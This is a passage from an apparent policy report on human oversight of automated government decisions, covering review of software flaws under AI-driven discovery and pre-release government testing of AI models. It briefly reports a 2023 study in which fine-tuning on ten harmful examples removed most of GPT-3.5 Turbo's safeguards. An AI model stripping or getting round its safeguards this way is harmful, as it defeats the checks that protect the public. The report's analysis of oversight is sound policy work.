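But staff caught many scores that were too low. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that belonged in the highest-risk group whatever score they saw. Among investigated reports in the 11–15 range, the social workers who visited the families opened cases for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers' decisions provide a separate check because a "correct" score was only what the model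 would have produced without the fault, and it could still have been wrong about the child.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had mistakenly marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, compared with 66% of all reports it marked that way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they could hear the caller and look up the original records, which were still correct when the score was wrong. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. New employees who have always had a score might do worse, but the study could not test this. It also could not show that anyone had noticed the fault. Staff may have judged each report on what the caller told them, which would have protected families just as well.

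This result is more encouraging than most of the laboratory evidence on automation bias, and it comes from trained staff making real decisions. But these staff had information that did not depend on the software, and a reviewer who reads only a machine's summary would not.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has since given asylum officials summaries, written by a language model, of interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in pilots, officials with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. Sampled decisions from the two groups passed quality checks at similar rates.

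However, specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the quality result applies only to summaries that a person had already approved. The check also takes time. With 91% of summaries usable, the average saving is about 21 minutes per summary produced, so a longer check would cancel it.

The other evidence is thin. Officials timed themselves, and the comparison group handled only 95 cases. Of 26 survey respondents, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. Some officials complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The AI assistant in the Los Angeles debt trial quoted the supporting lines, which makes checking much faster.

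The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), was asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers. He replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He also mentioned regular quality checks on decisions, but no specialist check of each summary, and said arrangements for evaluating the tool were still "being set out".

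Reading the full transcript is the right safeguard, but it makes large savings in reading time hard to achieve. A summary can still save some time by reminding an official of a case he has already read. If it saves much more than that, officials have probably stopped reading parts of the transcript. Asylum seekers can't easily catch the resulting mistakes because they don't see the summaries. According to a legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration law website, they also aren't told that the Home Office uses AI on their claims.

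### When a score counts as the decision

Governments usually answer criticism of such tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. The European Court of Justice limited that defence in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A woman who had been refused a loan because of her SCHUFA score asked the agency how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions.

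European data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them. The court held that the agency's calculation of the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could lose this protection, because the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. The law allows exceptions, for instance where legislation authorises the automated decision and protects people's interests.

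It is hard to tell when a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score, and the court set no percentage. Agreement between score and decision doesn't prove it, because a careful official will usually agree with an accurate score. A better test, suggested by the Allegheny fault, is whether decisions change when the score changes but the facts do not. A visa official who granted almost every application rated green might fail that test, or might be seeing many good applications.

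The ruling does not bind British courts, since Britain had left the EU. It also protects people, so it would not directly apply to a decision about a software flaw or an AI model. But its reasoning would be useful there, because an official's signature shows little about who made the decision if the official relies on a score he can't examine.

### Rules that nobody voted on

Michigan's averaging was in effect a general rule that people earn the same amount every week. To adopt such a rule openly, an agency would normally have had to publish it and take comments, and employers or unions would probably have pointed out the problem at once. Citron (2008) had already argued in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems both decide individual cases and make rules, without following the proper procedure for either. Programmers inevitably change a rule when they turn it into code, and the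 public, elected officials and courts can't review the change.

She also identified a problem with the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which compares what a safeguard costs with the harm it prevents. Working out how a computer system reaches its decisions has a high fixed cost, but one examination can correct every case that the system decides. If it costs *F* and prevents an average harm of *h* in each of *N* cases, it is worth doing when

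*N* × *h* > *F*.

Suppose an expert charges $200,000 to find the averaging rule in Michigan's software. No judge would order that for one claimant who stood to lose $2,000, but for 1,000 such claimants, finding the rule would prevent up to $2 million of losses. A higher volume of cases therefore makes examining the rule much more worthwhile, even though it makes individual review harder. Citron wanted officials to investigate the system themselves as quality control, instead of waiting for a claimant to challenge it.

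Government lawyers in Australia already knew about the averaging, so publishing the rule would not have been enough. Someone outside the department also needed the power to stop the averaging.

### Which systems worked

These systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove why some succeeded, but the consequence of a mistake seems to matter most. A disability claim that the model misses still gets an ordinary review, whereas a mistake by Michigan's software could cost an innocent person her wages. An agency can tolerate a fairly inaccurate sorting algorithm if someone will still properly examine the cases it gets wrong.

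Human reviewers helped when they had independent information. Allegheny's staff could consult the original records, while the Michigan employees who accepted averaged wages repeated the machine's error. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* argues that every significant decision needs a human judge, an explanation, a chance for the person affected to present their case and a right of appeal. Those are good minimum requirements, but Michigan and Australia both had appeals, and the errors still continued for years.

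Almost all of Michigan's fraud findings failed on appeal, and Australian tribunal members explained exactly what was wrong with averaging, but the appeals had no connection to the people running the systems. An agency could automatically suspend any rule that leads to a run of lost appeals until someone independent has checked it. Sorting systems also need random checks of the cases that nobody appeals, and their data should not count the systems' own past outputs as evidence.

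Whether officials can override the software freely seems to matter less. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to drop the highest-risk reports, and staff still dropped a third of them. The visa service had a similar requirement for granting applications rated red, and officials granted about half of them.

The safest systems also saved the least work. Under Quick Disability Determination, an examiner still decides every claim, and Allegheny's staff investigated as large a share of reports with the tool as without it. Robodebt increased volume by far the most, by removing the investigation that would have exposed its mistakes.

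## Secret reviews of whether to disclose or keep a software flaw

The US government has reviewed so few software flaws that agencies can argue over each one individually, in secret, and have not needed an algorithm to sort them. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) led to 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. With AI, agencies could soon have thousands of flaws to review.

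### How the process began

During the Cold War, keeping a flaw secret put Americans at little risk, because the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment. The risk grew once everyone's computers ran the same software. Healey (2016), a Columbia University researcher who had worked on cyber policy in the White House, describes how the National Security Agency (NSA) weighed internally in the early 2000s whether to disclose flaws or keep them secret, with its director making the final decision.

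In 2010 a government-wide policy gave other departments a say in whether to disclose a flaw. It covered flaws that the government or its contractors discovered and flaws that companies or foreign allies told the government about, according to the redacted version the U.S. government later released, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015). But agencies didn't follow the policy for its first three years, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The NSA reviewed its own discoveries instead of bringing them to the National Security Council. President Obama revived the process in 2014 and made disclosure the default.

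Two leaks then showed the harm that keeping a flaw secret can do. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools. Some relied on apparently unknown flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which American companies used widely. Healey concluded that the NSA almost certainly should have disclosed those flaws. In April 2017 the group released a stolen tool for breaking into Windows, so attackers did not need to rediscover the flaw it used. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals across England.

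### How an agency gets permission to keep a flaw

In November 2017, the White House published new rules, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. They apply when the government learns of a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known.

1. The agency that has the flaw describes it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
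2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake in the decision have five business days to agree or object.
4. If one objects, experts from the agencies involved meet within seven business days to look for agreement.
5. If they find none, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. Ten departments and agencies sit on it, from Commerce and the Treasury to the CIA. They vote if they can't agree, and an agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials.
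6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency tells the vendor, when possible within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders a year later. If criminals or a foreign government start exploiting the flaw in the meantime, the board has one business day to decide again.

The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how the government may use the flaw.

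The criteria are a list of questions without weights. Officials ask how widely people use the product, whether attackers could find the flaw themselves, how much damage they could do, and whether the vendor would produce a patch and users would install it. To assess the case for keeping the flaw secret, they ask how valuable it is against important targets and whether there is another way to reach them. They also consider relations with companies and foreign governments. Officials should disclose the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

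The board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign partner under an agreement that restricts sharing. The agency reports these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many each agency has. This could exclude many flaws from review. Healey cites a report that the NSA set aside $25.1 million to buy flaws in 2013, enough for at least 100 to 625, though it isn't clear how many came with such agreements.

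Britain published its own process in 2018. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, runs it, and technical experts try to settle each case before a more senior board takes it up. As in the United States, officials start from a presumption of disclosure and reconsider kept flaws at least once a year. GCHQ also exempts some flaws, including those an ally has already put through a similar review. The main difference is that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge independent of GCHQ, can examine how the British process works, while the American board has no such outside supervisor.

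### What 39 disclosures reveal

Of the 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, agencies had submitted 29 that year. The board had decided in earlier years to keep the other 10, then reversed those decisions. ODNI did not publish how many flaws the board reviewed or kept, or how many flaws agencies excluded from review.

Officials had long said they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that rate applied to the new submissions, the board kept only about three secret. This would fit Healey's 2016 estimate that the government held a few dozen zero-days and added perhaps fewer than ten a year, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands many experts assumed.

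The 10 older flaws fit less well. If the board released 10 and its stock of undisclosed flaws did not shrink, it must have kept at least 10 new ones, and so disclosed at most 74% of that year's submissions. But the stock may have shrunk, or 2023 may have been an unusual year.

Outsiders have had little other information about these reviews. The 2017 rules require a public annual summary, but *To Patch or Not to Patch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, found that none had appeared. Congress later required public figures for every year from 2018 on, but only those for 2023 were available when Zetter wrote in early 2025.

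A hundredfold increase would bring the board's agencies about 4,000 flaws a year, or 16 every working day. With five business days to respond, each agency would have about 80 open at a time. If they disputed one in ten, the board would have 33 cases at each monthly meeting, or about 15 minutes per case in an eight-hour day.

They would probably dispute fewer than that, because an agency that objects has to study the flaw, explain its position and send experts to a meeting, while staying silent takes no work. Overloaded patent examiners and immigration officials tended towards whichever outcome took less effort, and here the easier outcome is to accept the submitting agency's recommendation. If that agency wanted to keep the flaw, the process could end up approving its choice with little scrutiny.

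Most flaws found by AI companies don't enter the process, because the finder tells the vendor directly. But agencies can also scan software with AI, and Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse, invites outsiders to send in their findings. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, points out that the executive order behind the clearinghouse sets no route for disclosing what AI models find. The 2017 rules cover flaws the government learns of, not only those it discovers, so an agency might ask to keep secret some of the flaws reported to the clearinghouse. Researchers who even suspect this could stop reporting to it, so the government should publicly rule it out.

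### When keeping a flaw pays

Suppose a flaw yields intelligence worth *V* a year, attackers find it at a rate of *a* times a year, and they would do harm *L* if they did. Keeping it pays only while

*V* > *a* × *L*.

The vendor may find the flaw too, which ends its usefulness. Call the vendor's rate *d*. The flaw then lasts 1 / (*a* + *d*) years on average before somebody finds it, and the chance that attackers find it first is *a* / (*a* + *d*). Over the flaw's life, the agency can expect

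intelligence worth *V* / (*a* + *d*), and harm of *a* × *L* / (*a* + *d*).

Both are divided by the same number, so the vendor's rate doesn't affect which is larger. A vendor that searches harder reduces the benefit of keeping a flaw and the danger in the same proportion. It does reduce how much depends on the decision. In the following invented example, *V* is $5 million and *L* is $50 million:

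| Situation | Attackers' rate | Vendor's rate | Average life | Intelligence value | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 0.04 | 0.10 | 7 years | $36 million | $14 million |
| Only the vendor has AI | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 year | $5 million | $2 million |
| Both have AI | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1 year | $5 million | $12 million |

The government should keep the flaw in the first two situations, but the gain from keeping it falls from over $20 million in the first to $3 million in the second, so a long review is harder to justify. In the third, the government should disclose the flaw.

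The model assumes steady rates, a quick patch after disclosure, and an agency that stops using a flaw once attackers have it. The attackers' rate also has to include theft, as the Shadow Brokers showed. Nobody can measure the harm well. Katie Moussouris, who once worked on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zetter that even the company struggles to judge a flaw's risk, because others build Microsoft code into medical devices, banking machines and other systems the company doesn't know about.

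Two studies in 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research organisation, studied about 200 zero-day flaws and their exploits from a private source. They estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a stock within a year, and that a flaw lasts almost seven years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,000 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They estimated that 15–20% had a second, independent finder within a year. In the invented example, disclosing the flaw becomes the better choice once the chance of rediscovery passes 10% a year, so the RAND estimate would support keeping it and the other estimate would support disclosing it.

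The studies differ mainly in what they could count. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that came from professionals who wanted exploits that would last, and they could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues used vendors' records, which include duplicate reports from before the patch. But many people search those vendors' software at once, often for rewards, so the rediscovery rate is probably lower for obscure software. Neither study could measure how often attackers find a flaw and keep it secret, and the decision to disclose or keep a flaw depends on that rate.

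### What AI does to the odds

AI should raise that rate, especially for flaws that an agency found with AI, because others can run a similar model on the same code. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Google has confirmed that attackers used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-step login, and calls it the first documented case. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has found new flaws with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. AI companies can restrict or monitor access to their own models, but they can do little about a model that people run on their own computers.

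The harm may also be growing. Google found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely (Kovacs 2026, *Google*).

None of this measures how fast attackers now rediscover flaws the government has kept secret. Mosk's study of the Glasswing firms is mildly reassuring, since attackers did not exploit more of those firms' flaws after disclosures doubled. But the study covered flaws that had become public, so it could miss attackers who use a zero-day and avoid detection.

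If the rate has risen for most flaws, the government should disclose nearly all of them, and weighing each one adds little. Suppose only 40 of 4,000 flaws are worth keeping, and a full review of each flaw takes 20 hours of officials' time across all agencies. Reviewing every flaw would take 80,000 hours. If agencies instead nominated the 100 flaws they most wanted to keep and disclosed the rest automatically, the reviews would take 2,000 hours.

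### The case for keeping some flaws

Intelligence agencies have serious reasons to want exceptions. In 2017 the White House argued that the government needs some way to act against very capable hackers who might otherwise go undetected. Police also use flaws to get into suspects' phones when encryption blocks other routes.

In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports that Matthew Green, a cryptographer, argues governments could run short of flaws to exploit if technology companies continually use AI to find and fix them. Each remaining flaw would then be worth more, so *V* in the formula would rise along with *a*, and the balance might not change.

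Disclosure also can't be reversed, and an agency that tells the vendor about a flaw usually loses the use of it for good. If it keeps the flaw, it can still disclose it later. A patch may alert a foreign target that somebody has been inside its network. Other governments may not disclose the flaws they find. RAND's *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (2017) warned that several countries were probably keeping zero-days without any proper process for weighing the consequences.

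The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest where few people at home use the software. Healey gives the example of a flaw in a Russian air defence system, which the NSA could keep without asking the Department of Homeland Security. The case is much weaker for common software, where disclosing a flaw also takes it away from Russian and Chinese hackers, whatever their governments' policies are. Disclosure is irreversible, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a hospital can't undo an attack either. And an agency with good AI tools may be able to replace a flaw it discloses, at least until vendors have fixed most of what those tools can find.

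### Proposals to change the process

Some of the people who know the VEP best now want to replace or rework it. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it decides which software flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI will find so many more of them. Daniel was Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and chaired the revived process. Jason Healey supported the process in 2016, calling it "a good process for a critical function."

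In June 2026 the security company Rapid7 presented the White House with a policy paper calling for an update to the VEP, among many other changes (*Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI*, 2026). Other critics want private-sector members on the board, agreed standards for assessing flaws, shorter retention periods and more frequent reassessment, according to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal. Private members might represent users better than spy agencies do, but they would not speed up an overloaded board, and some might work for the companies whose software flaws it discusses.

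Only the duty to report to Congress is in law. A president can change everything else, though the intelligence committees must be told. Healey warned in Zetter's article that the Trump administration could easily reverse the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless there was a reason to disclose it. The PATCH Act, introduced in 2017, would have put the review board into law, but Congress did not pass it. A statute would make the default harder to reverse, but it can't make anyone read the files, so the design of the review matters more than whether it is in law.

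### Disclosing by default, with a limited number of exceptions

A better process would disclose a flaw to the vendor automatically after, say, ten business days unless a senior official signed a justification for keeping it secret. If the agencies had too little time for reviews, more flaws would go to vendors, which is usually safer than keeping too many secret.

Congress could also cap the number of kept flaws at, for example, 50. Officials could then spend as long on each as they do now, however many flaws AI found. An agency that wanted to keep a 51st would have to persuade the others to give one up. Ranking two flaws is easier than estimating the dollar value of either, so the cap would partly avoid the problem Moussouris described. Any number would be arbitrary, though, and agencies might keep 50 flaws just because they could. The president would probably need power to exceed the cap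 in a crisis, with notice to Congress.

Agencies could get around the cap in two obvious ways. They could buy flaws under non-disclosure agreements, so those flaws have to count toward the cap too. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cyber officials, proposed in 2016 that agencies stop signing such agreements. Agencies could also leave AI findings unchecked. A scan might list 10,000 possible flaws, and an agency could say it had not "discovered" any of them until an analyst confirmed them, then confirm one whenever it needed a way into a target. Unconfirmed findings in common software should therefore also go to the vendor after a fixed period, if the vendor wants them.

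General rules for classes of software could settle many cases without discussion. The government might always disclose flaws in hospital equipment, power grids and widely used open-source code, but let agencies apply to keep flaws in foreign military systems secret. Such rules would work much like the Social Security grid in *Heckler v. Campbell*.

But agencies can manipulate how flaws are classified. A flaw in a Chinese firewall might come from an open-source library that American products also use, and an agency that wanted to keep the flaw secret could describe it as a flaw in the firewall. The rule should apply to the faulty code and everything that contains it, and someone outside the submitting agency should classify the flaw. The government could publish the classes of flaws it always discloses without revealing which foreign systems it can break into.

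Decisions to keep a flaw also need expiry dates. Yearly reconsideration made sense when flaws lasted seven years. If others take a year on average to find a kept flaw, they will already know about 63% of kept flaws by the first annual review, compared with 22% by a review at three months. Reviewing 50 flaws every quarter means 200 short reviews a year, which is feasible. The 10 flaws released after reconsideration in 2023 suggest that reviewing a decision again can change it. If nobody renews a decision in time, the flaw should go to the vendor, since otherwise agencies could keep every flaw by delaying the renewals.

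AI could prepare much of the file. It can search for products that contain the faulty code and test whether an exploit works. To help measure how easily others will find the flaw, officials could run publicly available models on the same code, on computers inside a secure facility, and count how often the models find it. If one scan has a 2% chance of finding a flaw and attackers run 100 independent scans, they have an 87% chance of finding it. Yet 50 test scans would miss the same flaw 36% of the time. So if a model finds the flaw, officials have a strong reason to disclose it, but if it doesn't, they have only a weak reason to keep it. Officials would also need to repeat the test at every renewal, because better models will arrive.

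The file should not make a recommendation, because an official who read that a flaw was safe to keep might trust that judgment too readily, as Bono's analysts did with emails that the AI agent had cleared. Quoting the test results and the affected code would make the file easier to check.

Finally, someone outside the agencies with a security clearance and direct access to the files should audit the decisions. With a cap of 50, the auditor could examine every kept flaw, and could randomly sample the much larger sets, such as unconfirmed findings and flaws that agencies had labelled as foreign. An inspector general could do this work, as the Justice Department's did when he checked the FBI's surveillance applications. A judge or court, as in Britain or under Section 702, would be more independent, provided they didn't rely on the agencies to report their own violations.

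The auditor should publish how many flaws agencies submitted, kept and excluded, and how long they had held the ones they kept. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public also doesn't know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. That figure would help show whether the arguments at the board affect its decisions.

### When vendors can't keep up

Disclosing flaws by default assumes that somebody will fix them, but even Microsoft has struggled to keep up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt, and a Microsoft manager described "a mad dash" to catch up. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. Hendrix and Faler (2026) write in *Bugmageddon?* that the outages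 suggest the rush to patch is breaking things.

Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Healey (2026) reports in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed exploitation has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years. Organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. This exposure begins when the patch is published, not when the vendor is privately told about the flaw.

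Slow repair changes the calculation. If disclosure would prevent only a share *f* of the harm, because the patch comes late or users don't install it, keeping the flaw pays while

*V* > *f* × *a* × *L*.

In the earlier example, keeping a flaw secret was no longer worthwhile once the rate at which attackers find it reached 10% a year. If disclosure prevents only a quarter of the harm, that threshold rises to 40%. An intelligence agency could fairly argue that reporting a minor flaw to an exhausted volunteer who already has hundreds to fix protects nobody.

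That is a good reason to send reports in order of danger, and perhaps to hold the least urgent ones until the maintainer is ready, but it doesn't justify letting an agency exploit the flaws in the meantime. Agencies should not use any flaw awaiting disclosure in hacking operations, because otherwise they would benefit from a long queue and have no reason to shorten it.

The government can also help with repairs. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, who calls for large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in automated repair. An agency that found a flaw with AI could often send a tested patch with its report. It should then check whether the vendor released a patch. The intelligence agencies told Congress that they don't record how many of the 39 flaws disclosed in 2023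 were fixed by vendors, so nobody can say whether those disclosures made anyone safer.

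## Government review of AI models before release

Governments should find it easier to keep up with model approvals than with reviews of software flaws, because only a few companies train the most capable models and each releases a few a year. But developers keep changing a model after its release and sell it in many versions. The American review is voluntary, and most of it is secret, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it is.

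### Executive Order 14409

President Trump set up the current review in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which also created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for reviewing only models with advanced hacking abilities:

- Agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
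- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

Developers can decline all of this. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, and it doesn't specify what officials should do if they find a model too dangerous. They can warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to stop a release. The order covers a model that could help someone make a biological weapon only if the model is also good at hacking.

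The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describes them as a review before public release. If those partners test the model for two months, the government could have three months with it before the public gets it. A developer could also release the model to partners and the public on the same day. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

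### Who does the testing, and what they publish

The NSA has a key role in the testing. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Commerce Department has its own small testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which used to publish its evaluations. In May the department announced security-testing deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the details from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

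CAISI has since stopped publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the unit to pause public reports while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but the halt in publishing is well documented. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for the reports to resume on 30 June (Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that the unit was still not publishing and had no permanent leader. Khanna (2026), in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, complained that the administration had ousted one leader, the researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Officials have also asked the unit's staff to report informally to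 a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This request raises doubts about the unit's independence.

The rules for the voluntary review are secret too. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked Trump in September to publish them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government. Outsiders therefore cannot check how long officials spend on a model, how often they object, or whether a developer changes anything as a result. The review may be excellent, but the public has no more evidence of that than it had about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process before the first figures came out.

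### The September accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on what models can do during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who also does, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is broader than the executive order because it covers biological and chemical risks and models that break into systems unprompted. It isn't law, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to police themselves.

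The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

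### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive wants a binding law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *AI*, a commentary on the essay (Parekh, 2026), sets out the details. Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, since a model can be stolen or go wrong before anyone sells it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would then examine it. The government could block a release or even a training run, but only through a defined procedure, so that officials couldn't act arbitrarily or in secret. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train a model.

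Amodei also proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei's wait is a minimum, whereas the executive order's 30 days are the most time the government can expect. A minimum protects a reviewer better, but only if somebody uses the time to examine the model.

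*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal has little support outside Anthropic so far. The proposal would let states impose stricter rules in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). That protects the public if the federal review is weak, but several governments might then have to review the same model.

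### How one approval becomes thousands of decisions

Suppose that in a year, six developers each release four frontier models, and a government agency employs 50 testers who each work 1,500 hours. The testers have 75,000 hours for 24 models, or 3,125 hours per model, which seems like enough.

But a model that officials tested in March may behave differently in June, after the developer has retrained it to refuse fewer harmless requests. The same model may be safe as a chatbot and dangerous with a web browser, a code editor and permission to work unattended for a week. If each model gets a monthly update and comes in five set-ups, and officials judge four kinds of risk, they face

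24 × 12 × 5 × 4 = 5,760

decisions a year, with 13 hours for each. All these figures are invented, and many of the decisions would be nearly identical. But they leave out the copies that customers fine-tune, meaning that they train the model further on their own examples.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can screen fine-tuning requests. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can review what people do with their copies. Officials should therefore judge an open release as if the safeguards were gone.

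Test results multiply as well. If each of the 5,760 decisions relies on 10,000 automated test conversations, there are 57.6 million conversations to assess, and another model will have to read nearly all of them. Officials then depend on a summary from that model, which may have the same blind spots as the model being tested.

### When the deadline passes

A fixed deadline makes overload dangerous in a way that a long queue doesn't. A disability claimant stuck in a queue hasn't yet received a payment, but a developer whose review is unfinished on day 30 can go ahead. Under the simple queueing model for one reviewer, the share of reviews still unfinished after a time *T* is

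*e*^(−(*μ* − *λ*) × *T*),

where *μ* is how many reviews the team can finish in a month and *λ* is how many arrive. Suppose it can finish four. With one arriving a month, 5% of reviews miss a one-month deadline. With three, 37% do, and with 3.8 it is 82%. These figures assume that the team keeps working on reviews that are already late. If it drops them, fewer new ones will miss the deadline, but the dropped ones never get finished at all.

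A deadline can cut off unfinished reviews, and it can also weaken the ones that finish on time, because reviewers may rush to meet it. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that US drugs approved shortly before the Food and Drug Administration's deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012.

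Some agencies keep control despite having deadlines. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plan, unless the Food and Drug Administration orders a hold. American merger reviewers also usually have 30 days, but they can extend the wait by formally requesting more information. The executive order also provides 30 days, but it gives the government no power to order a hold or extend the wait.

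### China's registration of AI services

Since August 2023, China has required developers to register generative AI services that are offered to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people. A developer first tests its own service. Under a 2024 technical standard, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination, and must draw at least 1,000 for a test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The developer submits the results to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. That office examines the service and passes the application to the national office.

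By the end of 2024, China's regulator had registered 302 services, including 238 that year, or about one every working day. Another 105 applications ran on models that were already registered, so they only had to notify the local office. China therefore saves work by reviewing a model once and letting many products rely on that decision.

The counts don't show how many services the regulator refused, so they don't show whether its review is a formality. It seems to be more than that. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked other companies what to change, and passed after months.

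But the system mainly controls what models may output, and a fixed set of questions works better for that than for finding rare dangers. If one request in a million gets a catastrophic answer, 1,000 random questions have a 0.1% chance of including one such request. A service handling ten million requests a day would still give about ten of those answers daily.

### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

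By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. Most were authorised after the maker showed that the device was about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement works badly for software that improves whenever the maker retrains it on new data.

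Since 2022, the law has let the agency approve a device together with a plan for later changes to it. The plan must describe the changes, explain how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assess their risks. Changes that follow the plan need no new application.

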